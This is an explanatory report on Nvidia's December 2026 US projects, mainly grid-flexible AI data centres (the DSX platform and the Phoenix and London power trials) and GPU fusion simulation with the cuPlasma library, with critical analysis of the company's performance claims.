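# Nvidia's December 2026 US projects in energy, fusion, wireless sensing, robotics, healthcare and quantum computing

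## What Nvidia announced in Washington on 1 December 2026

Nvidia is a US company that designs processors for artificial intelligence, graphics and scientific computing, along with related computers, networking equipment and software. On 1 December 2026, at its GTC conference in Washington, D.C., it announced US projects that use its products in energy management, fusion research, wireless sensing, robotics, healthcare and quantum computing. The projects have little in common technically, but Nvidia made the same economic argument for all of them, that computing infrastructure raises American productivity and speeds up American research.

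GTC, short for GPU Technology Conference, is Nvidia's recurring event for developers and customers. The Washington edition ran from 30 November to 3 December 2026, with a day of workshops followed by three days of talks and exhibits at the Ronald Reagan Building and other venues. Nvidia (2026) invited policymakers and public sector staff as well as developers, researchers and industry partners, and promised to show them how "super intelligence (SI)" is speeding up economic growth and scientific discovery. Here the term means AI, although it usually refers to a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*, explains that the Trump administration is pushing the term as a replacement for "artificial intelligence".

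Nvidia announced its projects in the six fields in one of many press releases. *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破* (杨, 2026), a Chinese round-up of the event, also lists a design with SpaceX for data centres in orbit, a partnership with the chipmaker Cerebras, a new server for AI agents, the Nemotron 4 family of open models and an expansion of manufacturing in the United States.

### The vocabulary

A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor in every ordinary computer. It has relatively few, powerful cores (the parts that carry out instructions) and handles long sequences of varied steps well, in which each step depends on the one before. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has thousands of simpler cores that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Nvidia's current Rubin GPU has 28,672 of them, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA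 cores*. Engineers first built GPUs to calculate pixel colours, but the design suits any job that splits into many similar calculations, such as training a neural network. It also suits simulating a hot gas, because a program can divide the space into small cells and update them simultaneously. Calculations that don't split up this way gain little from a GPU, which is a large part of why speed-ups differ so much between tasks.

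To run a CPU program on a GPU, programmers have to rewrite its heavy calculations, and CUDA is Nvidia's programming system for doing that. CUDA-X is its collection of ready-made libraries for particular kinds of calculation, so a physicist can call a routine instead of writing one. The December announcements added a library called cuPlasma, which simulates how plasma, the electrically charged matter inside fusion experiments, responds to magnetic fields and radiation. Nvidia has a commercial reason to write such libraries because they run on its own chips. 杨 likewise sees the company's open models, training data and tools as a way to keep business customers on CUDA.

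Nvidia's home page, *World Leader in AI Computing* (2026), sorts its catalogue under headings such as data centre, networking, gaming, workstations, embedded systems, cloud services and software. Nvidia uses "platform" to mean a set of chips, systems and software, drawn from several of these headings, that it sells or offers for use together. The DSX platform, for example, is for building AI factories, Nvidia's name for data centres built to train and run AI models. In the factory metaphor, the product is tokens, the units of text or other data that a model processes, so Nvidia advertises DSX by the cost of tokens per megawatt of electricity.

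An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and data. For example, it might read a folder of files, run an analysis program, look at the result and decide what to run next. Agents are useful, but they are also a security problem because software with access to files and programs can damage them. Nvidia addresses this with OpenShell, open software that runs agents in a confined environment under rules set by the user. Delgado (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* that OpenShell is coming to products from the AI search company Perplexity and the business software company ServiceNow. The press release also mentions OpenShell in its healthcare section, where the agents are meant to help medical researchers.

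### The six fields and the partners

The summary that opens Nvidia's press release names partners in only some fields. For energy management it mentions only "energy leaders", and for quantum computing it cites the Department of Energy's targets without naming anyone working with Nvidia to meet them. Other accounts supply some of the missing details. EconoTimes' *Nvidia introduces fusion simulation software in US energy work* (2026) describes the fusion collaborations, and TMTPost's *英伟达推出cuPlasma计算库，加速核聚变研究及新能源开发* lists the five organisations developing cuPlasma with Nvidia. *NVIDIA Advances Wireless Networks as Platforms for Physical AI* (Velayutham, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, names several more partners in wireless, and 杨 names others in wireless, robotics and healthcare.

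| Field | What Nvidia announced | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Energy management | The DSX platform, to help AI factories adjust their power demand to conditions on the grid | "Energy leaders", without names in the summary |
| Fusion research | The cuPlasma library, and a computer replica of a fusion machine | Pacific Fusion, Inertia Enterprises and Commonwealth Fusion Systems (fusion companies); Lawrence Livermore, Princeton Plasma Physics and Savannah River (national laboratories) |
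| Wireless sensing | Mobile networks whose computers also run AI, and software that locates objects from radio signals | T-Mobile (mobile operator), Nokia (network equipment), AEG (sports and live events), Highway 9 Networks (private mobile networks), Booz Allen (government contractor), DeepSig and Unikie (software), WNC (radio hardware), Northeastern University |
| Robotics | Open models, simulation tools and onboard computers for robots | Aigen (farm robots), Agility and Boston Dynamics (walking robots), Rovex (hospital robots), Skild AI (robot software), Foxconn (electronics manufacturing) |
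| Healthcare | Agents for medical research and laboratory work, and development of autonomous medical robots | Verily Health (health data and AI), the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (a US government funder), Danaher and Tecan (laboratory instruments), Medra (automated experiments) |
| Quantum computing | An error-correction result that uses Groq 3 LPX, a rack of chips built to run AI models with very short delays | No names in the summary |

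The companies Nvidia lists as partners have varied relationships with it, so the length of the list is a poor guide to how much anyone depends on the technology. WNC contributes hardware to Nvidia's wireless effort. Pacific Fusion is helping to develop cuPlasma and has also used existing Nvidia software to turn simulation data into 3D images. Foxconn is using one of Nvidia's robot models in server manufacturing and separately builds Nvidia's equipment.

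Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, made the economic argument that connects the projects. "Computing infrastructure is an engine of American productivity," he says in the release, adding that Nvidia and its partners are giving science and industry the tools for breakthroughs that strengthen the economy. In a press briefing covered by Takahashi (2026), in *Nvidia touts data center contributions to the economy*, he also credited AI investment with a quarter of last year's US growth and a million net new jobs since mid-2023. In his argument, companies and governments spend money on computers, researchers and firms use them, the work goes faster or better, and the economy produces more per hour worked, but a signed partnership is evidence only for the early steps.

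### The Genesis Mission and the $1 billion commitment

The research half of Buck's argument relies heavily on the Genesis Mission, a government programme that President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. He put it under the Department of Energy, which runs a network of national laboratories and some of the world's largest supercomputers. The programme applies AI, supercomputing and, more recently, quantum computing to scientific research. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Scientific productivity has no agreed measure, so it may be hard to tell in 2035 whether the programme succeeded.

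The Genesis Mission has grown quickly. In May 2026 the Department of Energy set up a consortium, which by July had more than 340 members, including 157 private companies, 142 universities and 16 national laboratories. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that at a summit in Washington that month, the department announced the first 278 projects it would fund. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, put the federal commitments at more than $5 billion. The projects were chosen from more than 5,000 proposals, according to *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (EconoTimes, 2026). Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and head of the mission, called that the largest response in the department's history. If all 278 projects came from those proposals, roughly one in eighteen won funding.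 A second phase followed in October, with awards in quantum computing, fusion, particle accelerator design and microelectronics. Gil expects 15 federal agencies to bring their own money and researchers to the mission's shared platform in 2027.

In his interview with Zhang, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis from elsewhere. The dispute matters to Nvidia's argument because, to the extent that the reports are right, some Genesis research replaces other research that the department would have paid for.

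Nvidia joined early, signing a memorandum of understanding with the department. Nvidia announced at the time that the memorandum covers fusion, robotics and quantum computing, among other things, so three of the six December fields were on the agenda before the conference. The company is also building the department's largest research supercomputer, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and supports seven new systems at Argonne and Los Alamos.

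In its fusion post of 1 December, Nvidia said that more than 160 of the mission's first-phase projects used its technology and that 120 had received its support. A day later Buck said the company was involved in more than 170 first-phase projects and all 14 second-phase challenges. The three first-phase figures range from about 43% to 61% of the 278 projects of July. The 120 is probably the most informative, because most large research computers already contain Nvidia GPUs and a project can therefore "use Nvidia technology" without any help from the company.

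On 8 October 2026, at an event in Washington called Science: A New Golden Age, Nvidia committed $1 billion to US science over five years, or $200 million a year on average. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*, describes three channels:

- university research,
- quantum computing in the United States,
- cloud providers that serve government needs.

Nvidia has not disclosed how it divides the commitment between them, and Lilly found no itemised breakdown either. At least part of the commitment is in kind. EconoTimes, summarising Nvidia's post of 2 December, describes it as computing resources, staff and expertise, so the total depends partly on how Nvidia prices its own products and people. In-kind contributions are common in this programme. Microsoft pledged $60 million to the mission in July, $40 million of it in cloud and AI credits. Seventy partners,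 including Nvidia, have together committed $2.5 billion in computing resources, access to AI models and other support.

EconoTimes dates the $1 billion commitment to July, but Constantin and Lilly both reported it as news in October. Buck may have been referring to an earlier pledge to the Genesis Mission, or the summary may be wrong. October is the safer date because Constantin's report appeared on the day of the announcement.

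### What "deployment" and "up to" mean

A project can't raise productivity until people use it, and announcements are often vague about whether anyone does. This report therefore uses four labels for the projects. A project is *in use* when people rely on it for their ordinary work. It is *on trial* when it runs in a real or realistic setting so that its owners can see how well it works. It is *in development* while engineers are still building it, and *planned* when an organisation has announced it but not started building it.

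The word "deployment" can refer to equipment that is in daily use, on trial, still being assembled or only under contract. Booz Allen has shared computers at 10 US government field sites, which handle 5G traffic, sensing and other processing on one system. This could correctly be called "deployment at 10 government sites", but Velayutham uses the word "piloting", and three of the pilots take place in security exercises, so the project is on trial.

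Nvidia's press release speaks of "enabling" Highway 9 Networks' connected robots to navigate automotive factories, which reads as if they already do so routinely. 杨 writes that Highway 9 is testing its network in car factories. A more specific verb like "testing" is usually a better guide to a project's status.

The performance figures also call for caution, because nearly all of them come from Nvidia or from partners with an interest in the result. The seller therefore chose the task, the equipment and the basis for comparison. The figures may still be accurate, and in many cases nobody else has had the hardware long enough to measure anything.

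"Up to" marks the best result in a set of tests, or the best that the company expects. It carries no information about the average. Nvidia says that its new Vera RTX PRO Server runs agent workloads up to 200 times faster than a server with only conventional CPUs. 杨 points out that this applies to work such as simulation, engineering and data analysis, where the agent calls tools that CUDA-X accelerates, and that other agent tasks will not see such a gain. A little arithmetic shows how fast the advantage can shrink. Suppose an agent spends half its time on calculations that the server speeds up 200-fold, and the other half waiting for web pages to load. The whole job then takes just over half as long as before, a speed-up of about two. (The server is also not due on the market until the first half of 2027.)

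A speed-up against a stated baseline is more useful, because readers can judge whether the baseline was fair. EconoTimes reports such a figure for cuPlasma: a large three-dimensional simulation that took four months on 60 CPU-based systems took just over four days on 60 Rubin GPUs, which is about 30 times faster. The figures are consistent, and they show physicists how much sooner they would get a result. But the comparison matches the two sets of machines only by number. They may differ widely in price and electricity use, and a laboratory with a fixed budget would rather know the speed-up per dollar. The same article also reports a speed-up of "up to 60 times" for two-dimensional simulations on a single GPU, but this figure is considerably less informative because the article doesn't state the baseline.

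Velayutham writes that Nvidia "estimates up to 1.4x better detection accuracy" for its wireless sensing software, compared with non-accelerated methods that combine sensing and communications. This ratio doesn't show the starting accuracy. If accuracy here means the share of objects correctly detected, the improvement could be from 10% to 14% or from 70% to 98%, and only the second would be much use for guarding a perimeter.

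## Data centres that adjust their power demand to the grid

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI factories can draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, and that future ones may need a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). Before a utility can connect a site of that size, it often has to build substations and power lines, which can take years. In its energy announcement of 1 December, Nvidia says its DSX platform gives AI factories grid flexibility, the ability to change their demand when the grid needs it. The company has argued since the spring that flexible sites can connect sooner.

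### Flexibility, efficiency and backup power

Grid flexibility is a data centre's ability to adjust its power demand to the needs of the grid. For example, on a hot evening when air conditioners are running all over the city, a utility might ask a data centre that normally draws 100 megawatts to cut its demand to 75 megawatts for three hours before returning to normal.

Data centres have plenty of room to improve their energy efficiency, the amount of computing they get from each unit of electricity. ERCOT's *Increasing Compute Density Agentic and Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slide presentation on the Texas grid operator's website, estimates that only 600 to 700 of every 1,000 megawatts entering a large AI factory produce AI output. Cooling, power conversion, poorly used racks and failed jobs account for the rest. But an operator that eliminated this waste would probably install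 more chips and keep drawing 1,000 megawatts, even on hot evenings. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* that using less energy per token doesn't necessarily reduce peak demand.

On-site generators and large batteries can reduce what a site takes from the grid while its computers keep running at full speed. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, counts both as flexibility, along with shifting computing work, so a "flexible AI factory" may not slow its computers at all. The grid gets the same relief in each case, but a generator usually burns fuel near people's homes, and a battery costs money and eventually runs down. *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint* (Vincent, 2026) describes an Nvidia programme from October that sets technical requirements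 for battery storage and liquid cooling.

Backup batteries protect data centres from problems on the grid, but they can make those problems worse. On 10 July 2024, a power line fault in Northern Virginia caused many data centres to switch to their backup systems, which cut demand on the grid by about 1,500 megawatts. In July 2026, a similar fault cut demand by more than 3,000 megawatts, the largest such event on record according to Mughees and colleagues. Power stations were suddenly producing far more power than customers were using, and the voltage rose across the region. Grid operators therefore want data centres to reduce demand on request, by a known amount and at a controlled speed.

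### Planning for the peak

Power stations have to generate electricity as people use it, except for what batteries and reservoirs can store. Utilities therefore build enough capacity for the few busiest hours of the year, and part of their equipment sits mostly unused the rest of the time. Planners usually treat a data centre as a "firm" load, which must get full power at all times, including during rare emergencies. They assume it will draw its maximum power when demand from everyone else peaks.

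If a utility has 75 megawatts to spare at the peak and more at other times, a 100-megawatt site that always needs full power has to wait for new equipment. A 100-megawatt site that can reliably cut its demand by 25% could connect now, because it would draw only 75 megawatts when the grid is full. The benefit is that the utility doesn't have to build equipment for the other 25 megawatts first. The energy saved hardly matters, because a three-hour cut would save 75 megawatt-hours (25 megawatts × 3 hours), less than 0.01% of the 876,000 megawatt-hours that the site would use in a year at full power.

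This reasoning is behind a claim by Emerald AI, an Nvidia partner that makes software to control data centres' power use. In a spring 2026 press release, Emerald AI says that flexible AI factories could unlock "up to 100 GW" of US grid capacity. The figure comes from studies cited in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) and assumes that data centres cut their power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. Colangelo and colleagues describe this as far less than 1% of the time, but 200 hours is about 2.3% of a year. They may have meant the energy withheld, which is about 0.6% of the annual total.

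A national total is also a poor guide to any particular site. Mughees and colleagues explain that a region with plenty of electricity may still have little spare capacity at the proposed connection point, because that capacity depends on the local lines and transformers. The 100 gigawatts is best read as an estimate of how much demand the whole system could absorb if new data centres were flexible and in the right places.

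Data centres lose fairly little computing when they cut their power demand for short periods, although AI chips are expensive and their owners want to run them constantly. If output falls in line with power, a 25% cut for 200 hours a year loses at most about as much computing as shutting the whole site down for 50 hours. Opening the site just one week (168 hours) earlier would make up for more than three years of such losses. This works only if the utility offers an earlier connection. Otherwise, the operator gives up computing time in return for whatever discount or payment it can negotiate.

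### From the grid's signal to slower jobs

DSX has separate software for efficiency and flexibility. GamesBeat's *Nvidia releases Vera Rubin DSX AI factory design with broad support* describes DSX Max-Q, which gets the most computing out of a fixed power budget, and DSX Flex, which connects the AI factory to grid services and can also coordinate its demand with on-site generation. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA DSX gives infrastructure builders a full-stack platform for AI factories* lists three kinds of signal that DSX Flex responds to:

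- load shedding, when the operator orders cuts to prevent a wider failure,
- demand response, when customers reduce their use under an agreed scheme,
- pricing events, when electricity becomes unusually expensive.

Another component, DSX Exchange, passes data between the computers and the power and cooling equipment. DSX Sim lets designers test a site in simulation before they build it.

Choosing which jobs to slow down is the harder part. Emerald AI's Conductor software, which works with DSX Flex, does this using a method described in the company's papers with Nvidia and others. The utility sends a request that gives the size of the cut, its start time and duration, and how quickly power should fall and rise. Conductor predicts how much power each possible change to the running jobs would save and picks a combination that meets the target. It then compares the result with power measurements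 and adjusts.

In the Phoenix test, described below, each job had a label showing how much its user would let it slow down over three to six hours. Flex 0 jobs could not slow down. Flex 1 jobs could lose up to 10% of their average throughput (the work done per second), Flex 2 jobs up to 25% and Flex 3 jobs up to 50%.

Conductor can save power at a single site in three ways. It can cap a GPU's power, which makes the GPU run at a lower frequency and voltage. The cap takes effect almost at once, and a moderate cap slows many jobs only slightly, although tighter caps slow them more. Conductor can also pause a job or let it continue on fewer GPUs. For training jobs, both of these options require a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, so that the job can resume without losing progress.

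The software also has to decide how to divide the disruption among computing jobs. A "greedy" policy starts with the jobs that tolerate disruption best and affects as few as possible, while a "fair" policy spreads the slowdown across all of them. Colangelo and colleagues found that pausing jobs greedily affected the fewest jobs, and that capping power fairly gave the best average throughput. A cloud company might well prefer the greedy policy, because it would have to explain the disruption to fewer customers.

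Data centres must also restore their power use gradually. If every paused job restarted at once, demand could exceed its earlier level and create a new peak, which engineers call "snap-back". In Phoenix, the utilities required power use to rise over 15 minutes and stay below its level before the event.

### The Phoenix test

Emerald AI, Nvidia, Oracle, the utility Salt River Project and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, ran the test in May 2025 at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. They used 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs. At a typical 400 watts each, these draw about 100 kilowatts, roughly a thousandth of the power of the 100-megawatt site in the example above.

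The two main events, on 1 May and 3 May, were timed to the demand peaks of two local utilities. The utilities asked for a 25% cut from the cluster's average power, held for three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. The software met these terms both times without batteries or new hardware. In a re-enactment of a Californian emergency from August 2020, it cut power by 15% and then a further 10% at short notice. The team ran 33 experiments in all, with 212 jobs, and reports that every experiment met its power target and every job stayed within its agreed limits.

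A Flex 3 job could lose half its throughput and still count as "within its limits". The team assigned the labels itself, with advice from industry partners, and a paying customer with a deadline might have chosen differently.

How much power the software can cut depends on the mix of jobs. In one of the four mixes, 14 of the 32 eight-GPU machines ran inference (using a finished model to answer requests) that the software was not allowed to slow. If all the machines use similar amounts of power, cutting the total by 25% means cutting the other 18 machines' power by about 44%. With much more protected inference, a 25% cut would be impossible.

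Mughees and colleagues write that operators generally can't delay individual requests without breaking their promises on response time. Colangelo and colleagues agree that customers with strict requirements may refuse to be slowed, and suggest offering lower prices or better access to computing in exchange for flexibility. This seems reasonable for overnight batch jobs, but it won't persuade people waiting for a chatbot to reply.

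The test also had some technical weaknesses. The team profiled each job in advance, so the software already had data on how the job would behave. The team also measured the power used by the GPUs, whereas a utility is concerned with the power used by the whole site, including cooling. Colangelo and colleagues say that larger tests with measurements from an entire data centre are still needed.

### The 2026 trials

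A later trial in London, reported by Williams and colleagues in June 2026, addressed some of these problems. It used 96 of the newer Blackwell Ultra GPUs in a 130-kilowatt cluster owned by the cloud company Nebius. The cluster had fewer chips than the one in Phoenix and was tiny compared with an AI factory, but the test was considerably harder. For five days, jobs started and finished on a schedule that the controller did not have, and meters on the racks provided a check on the GPUs' own readings.

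EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent the cluster 22 requests containing more than 200 power targets, some with no warning, and it met them all. Some requests replayed real events, such as the surge in demand when British television viewers put the kettle on during a break in a football match. For a request that replayed the aftermath of a 2019 lightning strike, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. Longer requests were for cuts of 10% to 40% over two to ten hours. High-priority jobs kept nearly their full throughput because low-priority jobs took most of the slowdown.

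The London jobs were fine-tuning, training and batch inference, all of which can wait. Williams and colleagues tested the harder case, live inference, by moving work to another site. They set up identical clusters in Oracle data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago, each with 80 H100 GPUs and 60 kilowatts of power. They reduced the Ashburn cluster's power over 15 minutes and kept it low for three hours. As Ashburn's responses slowed, a load balancer sent more requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts.

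In Ashburn the average wait for the first token of an answer grew by about 30 milliseconds, which few users would notice. The rerouted requests came from a benchmarking tool that imitates users, although the term used in the paper's summary is "live inference traffic". The result is still encouraging because it offers a way to relieve one grid without making customers wait noticeably longer. It depends on the other site having idle chips and a grid with spare power, and a severe cold spell could strain both regions at once.

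Emerald AI also announced a demonstration in Hillsboro, Oregon, with the utility Portland General Electric. Emerald AI says it showed that AI factories can respond precisely to a utility's signals. The published results all suggest that data centres can adjust their power demand, but they come from small clusters running a mix of jobs, which makes adjustment easier. Companies have trained single models on 16,000 GPUs or more. A site devoted to one such run would have few unimportant jobs to pause, so it would have to slow the run itself.

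### Partners and sites

On 23 March, at the CERAWeek energy conference in Houston, Nvidia (2026) announced that it and Emerald AI were working with AES, Constellation, Invenergy, NextEra Energy, Nscale Energy & Power and Vistra on flexible AI factories. These sites could use adjacent power generation and storage to start operating before their full grid connection is ready. Nvidia's *Efficiency at Scale*, a post about the same conference, adds equipment makers such as GE Vernova and Schneider Electric to the list of partners.

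| Site or project | Partners, besides Nvidia and Emerald AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona (256 GPUs) | Oracle, Salt River Project, EPRI | On trial; test finished in May 2025 |
| London (96 GPUs) | Nebius, National Grid, EPRI | On trial; five-day test finished |
| Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago (80 GPUs each) | Oracle, EPRI, and grid and power companies including PJM and Constellation | On trial; test finished |
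| Hillsboro, Oregon | Portland General Electric, EPRI | On trial; demonstration finished |
| AI Factory Research Center, Virginia (96 megawatts) | None named in Emerald AI's announcement | In development; launch expected in 2026 |
| Flexible AI factories announced in March 2026 | AES, Constellation, Invenergy, NextEra Energy, Nscale Energy & Power, Vistra | Planned |

Emerald AI calls Nvidia's Virginia site the first commercial-scale AI factory with DSX Flex. Its 96-megawatt capacity is more than 700 times that of the London cluster, so it should show whether the software can manage cooling, thousands of GPUs and real workloads together.

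### Commitments that a grid operator can enforce

If a utility connects a 100-megawatt data centre to equipment with 75 megawatts to spare, it risks having to cut off other customers if the site fails to reduce its demand when the grid is most strained. Fining the data centre afterwards won't restore their power. Meeting more than 200 targets in London is a good record, but it covers only five days on a small cluster. Planners need to know whether a site will still cut its demand years later, perhaps under a different owner, when its chips are doing profitable work.

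Contracts can deal with part of this. Under a "non-firm" agreement, a data centre accepts that the utility may limit its power when the grid is under stress. Williams and colleagues note that some US grid operators revised their terms after a federal order in December 2025, which may let data centres apply for this kind of service. Mughees and colleagues cite one large commitment, 1 gigawatt of demand response at Google. But *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported in June that data centre companies and utilities were still looking for common operating guidelines.

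In September, Nvidia, Google and Emerald AI founded the AI Energy Management Alliance to speed up grid connections for flexible data centres. That month, Baglino, Troy and colleagues (2026) argued in *3 principles to make AI data centers good grid citizens* that well-designed data centres could make the electric system more resilient and affordable. They work for Heron Power, Nvidia, Invenergy and Emerald AI, so they stand to gain if utilities agree.

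Grid operators also worry about power swings that are much too fast for this software to manage. During training, thousands of GPUs may stop together to exchange results, and a site's power can fall from nearly full to about a quarter within seconds, then rise again just as sharply. In Northern Virginia, investigators traced a persistent grid oscillation of almost 15 cycles per second to a single data centre campus. A site could cause such problems even if it met every three-hour target. Preventing them requires suitable batteries, power converters and protection settings, so a utility would want rules for these as well as a promise to cut demand.

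### Energy over the whole year

Flexibility does little to reduce data centres' total electricity use. Cutting a site's power use by 25% for 200 hours a year would reduce its annual electricity use by at most about 0.6%, and by less if jobs are delayed rather than cancelled. US data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 (a terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours), and Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, projected 325 to 580 terawatt-hours for 2028.

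Supporters reply that many power stations could generate more outside peak hours, and that flexible jobs could use wind and solar power that would otherwise go to waste. The London cluster followed a signal, updated every five minutes, showing when the grid's electricity was cleaner. These benefits are real, but they come mainly from using existing equipment more fully. If demand grows as Berkeley Lab projected, the country will also need more fuel and new power stations, perhaps one day including fusion plants.

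## Simulating fusion on GPUs

Nobody has built a fusion power plant yet. Nvidia supplies software that helps physicists predict what will happen inside experimental fusion machines. The newest addition is the cuPlasma library, which is part of Nvidia's Genesis Mission work and builds on its $1 billion commitment to US science.

Fusion releases energy when light atomic nuclei join to form heavier ones, as hydrogen does in the sun. Most fusion projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which combine into helium and a fast neutron. The nuclei repel each other because they carry positive charge, so the fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees Celsius before enough of them collide hard enough to fuse. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their nuclei. Magnetic fields push on the plasma, but currents in the plasma also create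 magnetic fields, which change how it moves. This feedback is a large part of why plasma is hard to control and simulate.

### Magnets, lasers and electrical pulses

A fusion machine has to keep its fuel hot and dense long enough to release more energy than was needed to heat it. Denser fuel needs less time, and the main designs differ greatly in how dense the fuel is and how long it is held.

SPARC, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Massachusetts, is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber whose magnets keep the plasma away from the walls. The plasma is roughly a hundred thousand times thinner than air, so it has to hold its heat for around a second.

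The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses lasers instead. It fires 192 beams into a small metal cylinder containing a fuel capsule. The hot cylinder gives off X-rays, which blast away the capsule's surface, and the recoil drives the rest inward. The fuel becomes many times denser than lead and burns in less than a billionth of a second, before it flies apart.

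Pacific Fusion, a Californian company, wants to compress fuel with electricity. Its machine will release stored energy as an enormous pulse of current through a small target. The current creates a magnetic field that crushes the target in roughly a ten-millionth of a second. The design is attractive mainly because electrical pulses should lose much less energy than lasers on the way to the fuel.

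Physicists usually measure success by Q, the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy that reaches the fuel. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, writes that only one machine has ever achieved a Q above 1. In December 2022 that machine, the National Ignition Facility, got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a Q of about 1.5. But the lasers took around 300 megajoules from the grid to produce that light, so a machine can pass Q = 1 and still be far from supplying electricity.

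### Trying an experiment on a computer first

Fusion experiments are expensive, and a large laser can fire only a limited number of full-power shots each year. Simulations let researchers compare many designs and build only the promising ones. A simulation also calculates the temperature and density throughout the plasma, including where instruments can't reach. Researchers can also find out in advance which tokamak settings might let the plasma escape and damage the wall.

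A typical simulation divides space into small cells and stores a few numbers for each, such as density, temperature, velocity and magnetic field. The program calculates how much matter and energy flow between neighbouring cells during a tiny interval of time, updates the numbers and repeats, often millions of times.

Simulations can also be wrong. Before the National Ignition Facility began its main campaign, Lawrence Livermore's simulations suggested that it would soon ignite its fuel. The campaign ended in 2012 without ignition, which the facility achieved a decade later. The capsules had imploded less evenly than the simulations predicted, and small flaws had mattered more than expected. Physicists therefore consider how closely a program has matched past experiments, as well as how fast it runs.

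### cuPlasma's main test

Nvidia described cuPlasma in a blog post, *NVIDIA Expands Its Genesis Mission Work With New Fusion Technology*, which EconoTimes summarised the same day. cuPlasma's focus on magnetic fields and radiation fits a family of programs that model plasma as a fluid that conducts electricity and exchanges energy with light. Researchers use these programs mainly to simulate fuel compressed by lasers or electrical pulses. If cuPlasma belongs to this family, it will probably be less useful for simulating the turbulence that carries heat out of a tokamak, because many turbulence programs have to track how particles at different speeds behave.

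Nvidia cut the run time of a three-dimensional simulation with more than 2.2 billion cells from four months on 60 CPU-based systems to just over four days on 60 Rubin GPUs. At this 30-fold speed-up, a team running such simulations one after another could finish nearly 90 a year on the GPUs, compared with three on the CPU systems. Physicists could then use the simulations to search for a better design, rather than only to check one they have already chosen.

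The same speed-up shortens a simulation less if researchers also want more detail. Halving the width of each cell takes eight times as many cells. The program usually has to halve its time steps too, because in many methods a wave must not cross a whole cell in one step. That makes 16 times as much work, which a 30-fold speed-up more than offsets, although the simulation also needs eight times the memory. Halving the width again would take 256 times the original work, far more than the speed-up can offset.

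Nvidia's higher figure, up to 60 times on a single GPU, is for two-dimensional simulations. These assume that the plasma looks the same in one direction, for example all the way around a cylinder. They need far fewer cells, so researchers use them for quick surveys of possible designs. The assumption also means they can't show a ripple that grows on one side of an imploding target.

The third claim is that cuPlasma runs across multiple processors and computing systems with "up to 95% efficiency". Scaling efficiency is the speed-up from using many processors divided by the number of processors. At 95%, 60 GPUs would finish a job 57 times as fast as one GPU instead of 60 times, because communication and waiting would take up the equivalent of three GPUs.

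This would be a very good result, but efficiency tends to fall as researchers divide the same job among more GPUs. With 2.2 billion cells on 60 GPUs, each GPU handles about 37 million. If these form a cube, about 2% lie on its surface, where the GPU needs data from neighbouring GPUs. On 6,000 GPUs, each would have about 370,000 cells, with more than 8% on the surface, and would spend more of its time exchanging data. Engineers often avoid the problem by making the simulation larger as they add GPUs, which can add detail but doesn't make a given job finish sooner. EconoTimes doesn't report which kind of scaling Nvidia measured, or on how many GPUs.

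### Checking the comparison

EconoTimes doesn't name the program that ran on the CPU systems or the CPUs inside them, and the size of the speedup depends heavily on both. A "CPU-based system" could be a new server with two large processors or a much older machine with a fraction of the speed. Specialists may have tuned the program for years, or nobody may have optimised it recently. If better programming could have made the CPU version three times as fast, the GPUs' advantage would fall from 30 times to 10 times, and part of the apparent hardware benefit would come from rewriting the software.

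The account also leaves out cost and electricity use. GPUs would probably do better on both, but by less than 30 to 1. With 60 machines on each side, the GPU run used less electricity unless each GPU drew at least 30 times the power of a CPU system. If a GPU and its share of the supporting equipment draw 3 kilowatts and a CPU system draws 1 kilowatt, the GPU run would use about 18 megawatt-hours and the CPU run about 176. If a GPU with its supporting equipment costs ten times as much as a CPU system, a laboratory still gets three times as much simulation for its money.

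The more serious gap is that EconoTimes mentions neither of the two checks needed to establish cuPlasma's accuracy. Programmers first have to check that the software solves its equations correctly, for example by comparing its answers with those of a trusted program. Physicists then have to check that the equations describe real plasma, by comparing the answers with experiments. These checks matter partly because AI chips get much of their speed from calculating with few digits, and small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps in a physics simulation.

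Nvidia evidently sees a market for different hardware in this field. TechSpot reported that in November the company revealed a version of the Rubin GPU for scientific simulation. It has more than 50,000 cores, nearly twice as many as the current version.

### The partners' projects

Nvidia has five partners on cuPlasma and has joined a larger project to model SPARC. It counts more than 160 Genesis projects that use its technology, including 120 that it supports. Those figures cover the whole mission, so they don't show how many fusion teams depend on Nvidia.

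| Partner | Work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Fusion | Software for simulating fusion targets | In development |
| Pacific Fusion | 3D images made from simulation data with existing Nvidia software | In use |
| Inertia Enterprises | Helping to develop cuPlasma | In development |
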